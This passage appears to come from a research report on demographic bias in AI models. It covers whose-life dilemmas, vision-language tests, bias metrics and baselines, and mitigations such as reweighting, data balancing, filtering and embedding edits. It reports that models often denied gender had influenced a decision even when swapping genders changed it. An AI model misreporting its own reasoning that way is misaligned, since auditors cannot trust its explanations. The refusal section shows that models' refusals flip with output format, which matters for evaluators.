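These percentages cover only the decisions that changed, so they make the overall effect sound larger than it is. Qwen3-14B had the most one-sided changes, with 99% favouring the woman, but only 9.4% of its decisions changed. Across all the paired cases, it supported the woman's proposal 54.6% of the time and the man's 45.4%. The other models were closer to even. Some of the dilemmas involve life and death, but many concern smaller matters, so the result is more about whose side a model takes than whose life it saves.

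Models changed more of their decisions when the stakes were severe (6.8%) than when they were ordinary (6.0%). These figures are averages over every gender comparison in the study, including those with two men, two women or no stated gender. Models also changed decisions slightly more often when the two proposals rested on similar values. Gender therefore seems to matter most when the other reasons are close to balanced. Similarly, in the hospital experiment, the patients' circumstances mattered less when the medical difference was large.

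Liu and colleagues asked the models to state whether gender had influenced each decision, and the answer was often no, even when swapping the genders changed the decision. Asking this question didn't cause the changes in at least one model, Qwen3-Max. When it had to give only its decision, the share of decisions that changed after a swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. Liu and colleagues didn't run this check on the other six models. An audit that relies on a model's explanations would miss many of these cases.

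### Dilemmas in pictures

A robot or car would usually see the people in danger instead of reading a description of them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built 84,240 moral dilemmas to test whether this makes a difference. Six models received each dilemma as plain text, as a picture, or as the model's own written description of the picture. The pictures looked like scenes from a sandbox video game and included the text of the dilemma.

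In plain text, the models tended to favour women over men, the poor over the rich, the sick over the healthy, the less educated over the well educated, the young over the old, and civilians over criminals. The tilt toward women and poorer people matches the other experiments, although the exchange-rate studies didn't cover several of these models.

Nearly all of these preferences shrank toward zero when the models saw pictures. The models also became less sensitive to how many people they could save, so the smaller preferences are not clear evidence of greater fairness. In text, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and kill ten, and 60% of the time when it would save ten and kill one. With pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted almost every time, even when this killed ten people to save one.

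Another part of the study seems to suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues varied the number of people together with their race, gender and profession in the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one group instead of another. They estimated how much each factor contributed to the models' choices. When pictures replaced written descriptions, the contribution of the people's characteristics to Qwen3-VL-8B's choices rose from 58% to 95%, while the contribution of the number of people fell from about 22% to under 5%.

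The two findings can both be true. The percentages are shares of whatever influenced the choices, so characteristics can take a larger share simply because the number of people stops mattering. Combinations of characteristics may also matter more than single ones. A model could show no overall preference for women or for doctors and still respond when a female doctor is paired with a male labourer. Yang and colleagues found that, in almost every model, such interactions were strongest with pictures.

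They suggest that safety training covers mostly text and that the part of a model that processes images still carries skews from web pictures. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to linking image data with choices about lives, but it didn't vary the training data. They checked that the models could read the writing in the pictures, but that doesn't show that the models recognised each figure's race or profession. Some preferences could have faded because a model couldn't identify the figures. Photographs of real people might also produce different results from pictures of game characters.

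### Models that refuse, until the format changes

Many newer models decline to choose between people, at least in conversation. *KillBench*, a test for hidden biases from the company White Circle, measured how often models refused to make rescue and military choices. It compared refusals in ordinary text with refusals in structured output, where software forces the answer into fixed fields that another program can read.

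| Model | Rescue refusals, text | Rescue refusals, structured | Military refusals, text | Military refusals, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 2% | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

With structured output, most of the models almost always named someone to rescue. White Circle argues that the fixed fields still allowed models to refuse, because Anthropic's 4.5 models refused most military choices in the same format. Gemini Flash refused rescue choices more often with structured output (26%) than in text (17%).

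Refusing isn't always the better response, because somebody may die if a rescue system won't choose. The practical problem is that a developer could test a model in a chat window, see it decline to rank people, and then build it into software where it ranks them every time. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused dilemmas presented as text but almost never refused those presented as images.

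Refusal rates don't show which groups a model favours when it does choose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which went online in 2026, applies a method based on Mazeika and colleagues' to more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models choose which of two countries they would rather see gain influence or trust more to be a force for good, and which of two public figures they would support, trust or care about more. They give a brief reason before each choice, and the rankings leave out refusals. None of these questions is about whose life to save, so a high rank can't be converted into an exchange rate between lives.

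## What bias measurements can and cannot show

A bias score compares a system's output with a chosen standard for what it should have been. Changing that standard can make the same output look skewed toward one group or another. The score also depends on who labels the people in the pictures and on which details a test changes. Even a careful measurement usually shows only that a system treats groups differently, not which part of its training is responsible.

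### Eighty men in a hundred pictures of a doctor

Suppose an image generator makes 100 pictures of "a doctor", and 80 show men and 20 show women. We need a baseline to say how skewed that is.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, give a simple measure, which they developed at LinkedIn for ranked lists of job candidates:

skew = ln(observed share ÷ desired share).

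The observed share is a group's share of the first k results. The skew is zero if the observed share equals the desired share and negative if it is lower. Because the skew is a logarithm, twice the desired share (0.69) and half of it (−0.69) count as equally large departures. The measure works just as well for the 100 generated pictures.

| Baseline | Desired share of women | Skew for women | Skew for men |
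|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| Training pictures of doctors | 40.8% | −0.71 | 0.30 |
| US doctors, 2025 | 39.2% | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Doctors in Japan and Korea, 2023 | About 25% | −0.22 | 0.06 |
| US orthopaedic surgeons, 2025 | 7.0% | 1.05 | −0.15 |

The US figures come from the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). The figure for Japan and Korea comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The training figure is the share of women that Seshadri and colleagues found in LAION pictures whose captions contain "doctor".

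Women are underrepresented compared with the first four baselines and heavily overrepresented compared with the last. The comparison with Japan and Korea is inconclusive, because 20 women in a sample of 100 pictures is consistent with a true share of about 12% to 28%.

Skew also depends on k, the number of results counted. If all 20 women came after the first 50 pictures, the skew for the full 100 would stay the same, but a user who looked at only the first 50 would see no women. Geyik and colleagues suggest choosing k to match the number of results people see, such as 25 on a page. They also offer a score that covers every position in the list and gives more weight to the top, but it doesn't show which group is disadvantaged.

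### Choosing a baseline

Equal shares are a reasonable baseline for testing how a model fills in details that the user left out. The word "doctor" doesn't specify a gender, and an even split between men and women sets a target that doesn't reflect women's past exclusion from medicine. Equal shares are a much less reasonable target for ethnic groups of very different sizes. The score also depends on how many groups the analyst counts. With seven groups, the target for each is 14% of the pictures, but merging two of them raises it to 17%.

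A workforce baseline suits someone who wants pictures that resemble real hospitals, but the choice of baseline is difficult because the workforce varies by country and specialty. Women made up more than half of doctors across OECD countries on average in 2023, and over 70% in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In the United States, they are 67% of paediatricians. Workforce records are also incomplete. The AAMC has no race or ethnicity for 8.5% of doctors, a larger share than the 5.4% it lists as Black. If discrimination helped shape the workforce, a generator that matched it perfectly would reproduce the effects of that discrimination.

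Comparing a model's output with its training data shows what bias the model added. Seshadri and colleagues distinguish this from comparing the output with the real world, which tests the data and the model together. A model that faithfully copies a badly skewed collection shows no added bias when compared with that collection, though the researchers acknowledge that such copying may be undesirable. Many companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't compare it with the output.

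Even with the baseline settled, changing the prompt can reverse the result. Women appeared in 3.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures for "a portrait photo of a doctor" and 57.6% for "a photo of a doctor at work". Against the training share of 40.8%, the skew for women is −2.37 with the first prompt and 0.34 with the second.

When a system decides who gets help first, the most useful baseline is often each group's share of the people who need help. In the US health program that ranked patients by predicted cost, Black people made up about 12% of the patients studied and 17.7% of those selected for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that they would make up 46.5% of those selected if equally ill patients had the same chance of selection. Their skew is −0.97 against that baseline but 0.37 against their share of the patients studied, which makes the program seem to favour them.

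### Labels guessed from appearance

All these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to. For pictures from the web, researchers usually have only labels based on appearance.

To check the labels for LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

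Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For race, it averaged 0.64 between a person and the classifier and was 0.65 between the two people. If the labels were spread evenly over the seven groups and "unclear", chance alone would give 12.5% agreement. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that the person and the classifier gave the same label to about two-thirds of the pictures.

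The classifier agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a decent substitute for a human annotator. Neither can tell how somebody identifies, however. Disagreements were common among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. The finding that Middle Eastern people's share roughly triples beside crime words therefore applies only to people the classifier labels as Middle Eastern. Agreement may be lower for ordinary pictures, because the researchers used the classifier's labels to choose the sample.

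Perceived gender labels are much more consistent. In the same check, the classifier never labelled someone a man when the annotators had labelled them a woman, or the reverse. In a separate check of 200 pictures by Seshadri and colleagues, CLIP agreed with the majority of seven people 98% of the time. But these labels leave out non-binary people, and they can depend on clothing. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden. A count of women in certain clothes could therefore include people labelled as women because of those clothes.

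### When one model judges another

Many tests are too large for human annotators to label, so researchers often use AI models instead. For *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), a test set for generating pictures of several people, Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned each of about 94,000 faces an age bracket, one of six ethnic categories and one of two genders.

Other tests use a model to judge written answers. *FairLens* (2026) asks vision-language models 69 questions about each of 1,505 faces. Software can score the 38 multiple-choice questions directly. The other 31 are open-ended, and a language model checks the resulting 46,655 answers per model for bias based on appearance. Some questions can't be answered from a picture alone, so any confident reply to them is suspicious. The judge therefore needs less knowledge of particular stereotypes to spot a problem.

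A model used to detect bias may share that bias. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on photographs of people who had stated their own pronouns. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. It also gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but 38% of those who use "she".

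An error like this can change a bias score. Suppose four of the 20 women in the doctor pictures have short hair and the labeller counts them as men. The measured share of women falls to 16%, and their skew relative to the US workforce changes from −0.67 to −0.90. If the same labeller also counts the women in the training pictures, the errors partly cancel, but only if women with short hair are about as common in those pictures.

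Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem if they all learned from similar web images. Human review helps, although people may make the same guesses from hair and clothing.

### Test sets built with consent

CLIP's mistakes with hairstyles were visible only because the people in the photographs had reported their own pronouns. The photographs came from the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a test set that Sony AI released in 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They agreed to this use, were paid, and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI then tries to replace their photographs with similar ones.

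Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other sets of human images used to test fairness. Most came from the web, only four mentioned consent, and their creators had withdrawn seven well-known ones.

FHIBE also records details such as pose, lighting, hair and visible body parts, which can help explain conflicting results. Detectors found people with darker skin more accurately than people with lighter skin in FHIBE, but the opposite was true in FACET, an earlier test set. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the number of visible body points, such as shoulders and ankles, helped predict whether it succeeded. Among pictures where many of these points were visible, skin tone made no significant difference. This smaller sample may have hidden a modest gap, but the result suggests that some disagreements about detectors come from how people are posed or partly hidden in the test pictures.

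A test set with self-reported labels can still be unrepresentative. About 45% of FHIBE's pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe. The people in them tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre than people in web pictures, which probably makes them easier for models to recognise. When Xiang and colleagues divided the pictures by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, they got 1,234 groups, and the median group had only nine pictures.

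Cost is the main obstacle to using this approach for training. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, excluding staff time. At $10.75 a picture, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost $4.3 billion.

### What a paired test isolates

A paired test compares a system's answers to two versions of the same case, so it doesn't need an outside baseline. If only the person's gender changes and the answers differ more than they do when researchers repeat the same input, the gender change almost certainly caused the difference.

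Making two cases differ only in the trait being tested takes some care. For their triage test, Young and Matthews chose each replacement first name from names common in the patient's racial group, so that changing the gender wouldn't also suggest a different race. They left 22 cases unpaired because the medical problem was specific to one sex.

Paired tests can find differences that other checks miss. When a gender swap changed DeepSeek-V3.1's answer, the change put women at a disadvantage about twice as often as men. Comparing its urgency levels with later hospital admissions would not have revealed this, because they matched about equally well for both genders, with a gap of only 0.013.

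A paired test can also miss a disadvantage to a group. Suppose 90% of the people in one postcode area belong to group B, and a program gives everyone from that area a lower score. Many people from B will rank lower even if the program has no data on anyone's group. A paired test that changes only the group would find no difference. Researchers could change the postcode instead, but they couldn't be sure whether the program was responding to the group or to something else about the area, such as its income.

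Names carry several kinds of information at once, including gender, ethnicity, age and social class. Medical notes contain less obvious clues. Young and Matthews cite a study by Zhang that found wording in clinical text can trigger bias in triage even after explicit labels are removed. Their examples are medication names and the phrasing of a patient's complaint.

Young and Matthews tried to remove such clues themselves. When they removed the name, age and gender, DeepSeek's changed answers disadvantaged women and men equally often. When they left age in, the changed answers disadvantaged women 1.25 times as often as men. They attribute this to age, alone or in combination with the medical details. But the two versions of a case should give the same age, so it's hard to see how age could favour one of them. A leftover gendered word or chance may be a better explanation.

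Matched pairs are harder to make with pictures than with text, because changing a person's apparent gender or race usually changes their hair, clothing or the lighting too. Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by covering the person and leaving the background unchanged. Covering the person made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. CLIP may therefore associate people with outdoor scenes.

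A paired test shows how a system responds to one detail in a particular set of cases. Different wording can change the result, as it did for the choices about whose lives to save. The test can't show where the system learned its response, or which of the two answers is right.

### From bias inside CLIP to bias in its use

An association test is quick to run, so it would be a convenient way to warn developers about unfair decisions if it worked. Studies of language models give mixed results on whether it does. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in systems built on CLIP.

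Ramos and colleagues chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3. They trained only a small set of parameters connecting the two models, using the same data each time. The resulting systems could caption pictures and answer questions about them. The researchers then tested whether the more biased CLIP models produced the more biased systems, using several measures of bias by gender, skin tone and other characteristics.

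None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this test could easily have missed a moderate link.

Ramos and colleagues think the correlation disappeared because training made the systems more alike. The average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994 once they were connected to Phi-3. The researchers conclude that the original bias becomes largely irrelevant. That goes further than the evidence, because a correlation only reflects differences between models. If all ten CLIP models passed on the same stereotype equally strongly, every finished system would be biased and the correlation could still be zero.

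The link seems to be stronger when a system uses CLIP without further training, as the robot that chose the "criminal" block did. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues that found CLIP's biases carry over into tasks when it is used this way. They also cite research by Wang and Russakovsky on image models, in which bias from the original training persisted only when the later training data was scarce or itself biased. An association test is probably a better warning of bias in a system that ranks people directly by CLIP similarity than in a chatbot that has had a long period of later training.

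A single bias score may hide a lot of variation. Ramos and colleagues measured 29 CLIP models on a full collection of pictures, then on smaller groups of similar ones. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest for pictures with guitars. The models' ranking on sports pictures was almost uncorrelated with their overall ranking (−0.01). Some of this variation must be noise, since the smaller groups could have as few as 100 pictures. Still, a developer who wants to know how CLIP will behave in rescue scenes should test it on pictures of them.

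### Showing that a corpus caused a priority

To show that films or pictures caused a priority, researchers would have to change them, train the same model again and see whether the priority changes. The invented archive of 1,000 scenes shows how they could separate the two kinds of skew.

| Version of the archive | Group A rescued | Group B rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 of 800 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
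| Equal rescue rates | 432 of 800 (54%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Equal numbers of scenes | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

The researchers would train several copies of the model on each version, because two copies trained on identical data can still differ by chance. All the copies would get the same later training and the same paired tests, such as choosing which of two people a boat should reach first. If equalizing rescue rates reduced the preference for A by more than the variation among copies trained on the same version, portrayal skew would be part of the cause. The same comparison for the version with equal numbers of scenes would show whether frequency skew also contributes. A fourth version, with just as many edits to something irrelevant such as the weather, would check whether editing the scenes is enough to produce the change.

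Measuring the models' associations at each stage would also help. If the association with rescue weakened but the choices stayed the same, the priority would probably have another source.

Researchers have done parts of this. *WIDER-FAIR* changed which faces a detector learned from, and Cai and colleagues changed the preference data for a video generator, but neither looked at choices about whom to help. Bertsch and colleagues trained models on films from different decades, but those films differ in far more than how they portray people. Seshadri and colleagues cite 2023 work by Longpre and colleagues on how the selection of training data affects a language model's later performance, so the general method isn't new. For images, Girrbach and colleagues recommend studying racial bias with rebalanced data.

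An experiment with a small model could show that skewed films can teach a model to favor some people over others, but not that they did so in a particular chatbot. To test that, the chatbot's developer would have to retrain it with the film text replaced by the same amount of other text. This is expensive, and outsiders can't do it without the original data. The result could also be misleading if novels and news stories contain the same pattern as films. The chatbot might then make the same choices without the films, even though films alone would have been enough to teach it the pattern. To check for this, the developer would also need to remove the pattern from the novels and news.

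## What reduces the effect, at each stage

Developers can try to reduce a skew by changing the training data, the training process, the finished model, the prompts it receives, or the rule that turns its output into a decision. Most remedies that researchers have tested lower a measured bias without eliminating it, and some help one group but harm another. The experiments mainly measure links between gender and occupation or count who appears in pictures, so they don't show how much a remedy would change a choice about whom to rescue.

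### Copying scenes and weighting them

Repeating scenes of an underrepresented group removes the frequency skew but not the portrayal skew. The invented archive of 1,000 film scenes has 800 scenes with group A and 200 with group B. If a developer uses each of B's scenes four times, the groups appear equally often. B then has 240 rescues in 800 scenes, which is still a rescue rate of 30%, compared with A's 60%.

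Removing both takes a separate weight for each combination of group and outcome:

weight = scenes wanted ÷ scenes in the archive.

Suppose the developer wants each group to count as 500 scenes and to have the archive's overall rescue rate of 54%.

| Scenes | In the archive | Wanted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rescue | 480 | 270 | 0.56 |
| A, no rescue | 320 | 230 | 0.72 |
| B, rescue | 60 | 270 | 4.50 |
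| B, no rescue | 140 | 230 | 1.64 |

During training, the software multiplies each scene's penalty by that scene's weight. A predictor given only a person's group then learns to predict a 54% chance of rescue for everyone.

The drawback is that B's 60 rescues now supply 27% of the total weight, so anything else unusual about those scenes also counts 4.5 times as much. By a standard formula, the weighted archive gives estimates about as precise as 524 unweighted scenes would. The developer could instead discard scenes until the proportions were right, but only 222 would remain.

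Another method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each example with the groups swapped. In the archive, this would give both groups 540 rescues in 1,000 scenes. Swapping groups is much harder in a photograph than in a sentence. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) tested the method on models that combine pictures and text, where it reduced the gender gap by 6%. A version that used a third of the data reduced the gap by 3%.

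### Why balanced pictures can still produce a biased model

Weights can only balance what somebody has labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters. The researchers removed pictures from two collections, imSitu (activities) and COCO (everyday objects), until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They trained one model to recognise the activities or objects and another, the "attacker", to guess the person's gender from the first model's output alone.

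Random guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's answers, then had an attacker guess from those too. They measured bias amplification as the difference between the two success rates.

| Training pictures | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model's output | Difference |
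|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |

Balancing made the COCO model's output less revealing of gender, but the amplification did not shrink in either collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on features nobody had labelled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men across the collection. A model that associates children with cooking will predict "cooking" more often for women, even if the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

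Balancing also cut COCO's training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's average precision fell from 58 to 48 out of 100.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues later tried to balance some of these hidden clues too. Their 2024 method gives each image-caption pair a weight between 0 and 1, which serves as its chance of staying in the collection. For two groups and one label, the weights have to satisfy two conditions, within a small tolerance:

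average of weight × (group − 0.5) = 0

average of weight × (group − 0.5) × label = 0.

In the archive, "group" would be 1 for A and 0 for B, and "label" would be 1 for a rescue. The first condition makes the groups count equally, and the second makes their rescues count equally. The weights in the table above satisfy both conditions. The method can handle many groups and labels at once, and it favours weights that change the collection as little as possible. When applied to gender and occupation, it removed only about 10% of the pairs.

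Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models to test the effect of balancing the training data. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training greatly reduced a model's general tendency to link unrelated pictures with men. Links between gender and particular occupations changed more slowly, in proportion to the time a model spent on balanced data. They therefore recommend balancing from the start.

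Proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase" could indirectly link an occupation to a gender. Balancing these as well further reduced the general tendency toward men but made the links between occupation and gender harder to remove, probably because the software couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

Balancing the data made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because it had removed many pictures of people. A newer model, SigLIP, trained on data also filtered for quality, avoided this loss. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5% with balancing. In a test where it had to match an occupation with a picture of either a man or a woman, its strongest preference for one gender fell from about 69% to 65%, which is the best result here but still a clear skew.

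Google's next version used the same balancing techniques. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that one size of the old model linked random objects with men more than 85% of the time, while the new one was within about 7 points of an even split. The new model also had multilingual data and a different training method, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement. Differences in accuracy between richer and poorer households, and between regions of the world, barely changed.

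### How filters remove people

Before training, developers usually filter out material they consider unsafe or of poor quality, which can change who is represented in the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that, for this 2022 image generator, filters for violent and sexual pictures reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. A model trained on the filtered pictures produced almost only men when prompted for a chief executive, a stronger skew than in a model trained without the filters.

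OpenAI suspected that the web pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filters might also be biased. To correct the balance, it trained a small classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the filtered or unfiltered collection. If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, OpenAI gave that picture a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original values. This corrected the skew that filtering had added but left any skew that was already in the pictures.

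OpenAI also loosened the filter for its next image generator, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women.

Quality filters can have a similar effect even though nobody designed them to judge people. Many developers use CLIP to keep only pictures that match their captions well. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the standard version, which keeps the best-matching 30%, to 12.8 million image-caption pairs. In a sample of pictures with one face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterward, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%.

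The filter was also more likely to discard captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender", and websites from outside Western countries. It did not always favour the largest group, however. Among faces that CLIP's embeddings placed closest to each racial group, it kept Black faces most often, followed by White faces and then Asian faces. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some differences could arise because some websites have better picture descriptions than others.

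One remedy is to filter the training data less. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that training on a very large, lightly filtered collection improved results on culturally diverse tasks much more than on standard Western ones. They warn that CLIP-based filtering may reduce the data's cultural diversity. This approach requires a much larger training run and keeps more of the material that filters are meant to remove.

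Removing names from training data may also help. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models and found that CC12M, a collection whose creators replaced names with the word "person", was associated with less bias than most of the other collections. They suggest that removing names contributed, but they didn't test this separately.

Text filters create similar problems. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports describe. The filters removed harmful text but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

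A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at which groups the flagged sentences mention. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%). Every sentence compared had already set off at least one of four filters, so the figures don't show how often filters remove mentions of each group overall.

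Two students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the true error rate may be lower. Still, having people review a sample takes fairly little work and helps show what a filter is discarding.

### Changing the goal of training

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to predict gender from the numbers inside their picture model. They rewarded the picture model for recognising objects or activities while making those predictions fail. This adversarial method cut bias amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, a better trade-off than blurring the people in the pictures.

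Worst-group training is more suitable when a model makes more mistakes for one group. Instead of the average error over everyone, it minimises

the largest of the groups' average errors.

Sagawa and colleagues developed a widely used version, called group distributionally robust optimisation, in 2019. After each step, the software increases the weight of the groups with the most error:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × the group's error), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

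The number η controls how quickly the weights change. The invented pedestrian detector misses 8% of adults and 40% of children. If the two groups start with equal weights and η is 1, the children's weight rises from 50% to 58% after one step, and would reach 83% after five if the error rates stayed the same. Training would then strongly favor detectors that find more children, such as the other one in that example, which misses 10% of each group.

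Sagawa and colleagues reported improvements of 10 to 40 percentage points for the worst-served group on image and text tests, while average accuracy stayed high. They also found that large models needed stronger safeguards against memorising the training examples. A model that has memorised them makes almost no training errors for any group, so the group weights have almost no errors to correct.

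The method needs a group label for every training example, which web pictures rarely have. Labels guessed from appearance can be wrong, and asking people for sensitive information raises privacy concerns. In a later approach, developers first train an ordinary model, then give more weight to the examples it got wrong. They don't have to label the whole training set, but they still need some labelled examples to check the result.

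Worst-group training wouldn't remove the portrayal skew in the film archive, because it corrects unequal errors, and B's lower rescue rate is an accurate description of the archive. A predictor that learns the archive's rescue rates has an average penalty of 0.673 for A and 0.611 for B, since a 60–40 outcome is harder to predict than a 30–70 one. The method would therefore treat A as the worst-served group.

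Preference tuning offers another chance to intervene, as Cai and colleagues showed with reward data designed to favour women.

### Removing a group from the embeddings

If retraining is too expensive, a developer can edit the embeddings that a finished model produces. The simplest method finds a direction, b, that separates two groups, such as men and women. It then removes that direction from each embedding, x:

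new x = x − (x · b) b,

where b has length 1 and x · b measures how far the embedding points along it. If b is the direction of the first number in the list, the formula simply sets that number to zero.

Removing one direction from an embedding is rarely enough, because what remains may still reveal the group. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP embeddings of faces in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. They trained a simple classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what remained, so that the removed directions together formed a subspace. They did the same for race and age, then tested how well a new classifier could predict each characteristic.

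| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

An older method that replaced 100 of the 512 numbers in each embedding did little better than removing one direction. Gender could still be predicted from the embeddings 94% of the time.

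Removing more directions also erases other information. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, the classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 95% to 68%. This loss can make a model less useful, since matching a picture with a caption about somebody's father may require recognising gender. The researchers therefore removed only five directions in their practical tests. They also added back the average embedding of faces whose group was hard to predict, which helped preserve accuracy.

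In one of these tests, models had to recognise people's occupations. The table below shows the average difference, in percentage points, between how often a model predicted an occupation for one group and for the other.

| Model | Difference before | Difference after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 11.1 | 9.6 | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 11.6 | 9.9 | 52.2% | 51.3% |
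| XVLM | 11.7 | 9.9 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

The gaps fell by only about 15%, even though removing the same number of directions had erased much of the group information from the face embeddings. But a gap of zero may not be the right target. If the test photographs show more male than female soldiers, a perfect classifier will label men "soldier" more often than women.

The method worked better for image search. With gender-neutral captions, the average skew in the top 100 results from one CLIP model fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Roughly, a typical group went from 19% above its expected share, or an equivalent shortfall, to 7% above or the equivalent. The results varied considerably between runs, and XVLM improved less.

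For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the more common gender made up an average of 83% of each occupation's pictures before the change and 79% after. Each occupation had only ten pictures, so even a generator with no gender preference would average about 62% by chance.

A more precise approach is to edit the part of a model that carries the bias. CLIP's image side contains attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a picture. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) compared the output of 384 heads with embeddings of words for gender and occupation. They found four heads that appeared to carry gender bias and replaced each one's output with that head's average output over all the pictures.

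Replacing the four identified heads slightly reduced the overall link between gender and the model's mistakes, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Replacing four random heads from the same layers had no such effect on bias, so the improvement was specific to the identified heads.

The change was much larger for doctors. The original model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, and the edited one 55%. The share correctly labelled as doctors rose from 13% to 30%, still below the 38% for men. But the edited model's accuracy on pictures of nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, because it mislabelled more of them as doctors. The same procedure had almost no effect on age bias, which may be spread across more of the model. Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose bias, not as a remedy.

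### Adding diversity to prompts

An image service can change who appears in its pictures without changing its model, by having software add a gender or ethnicity to a prompt such as "an engineer" before it reaches the generator. In the test by Seshadri and colleagues, women appeared in 10% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers. If software added "woman" to 44% of such prompts, and the model always drew a woman when prompted to, women's share would rise to about 50% (44% plus a tenth of the other 56%).

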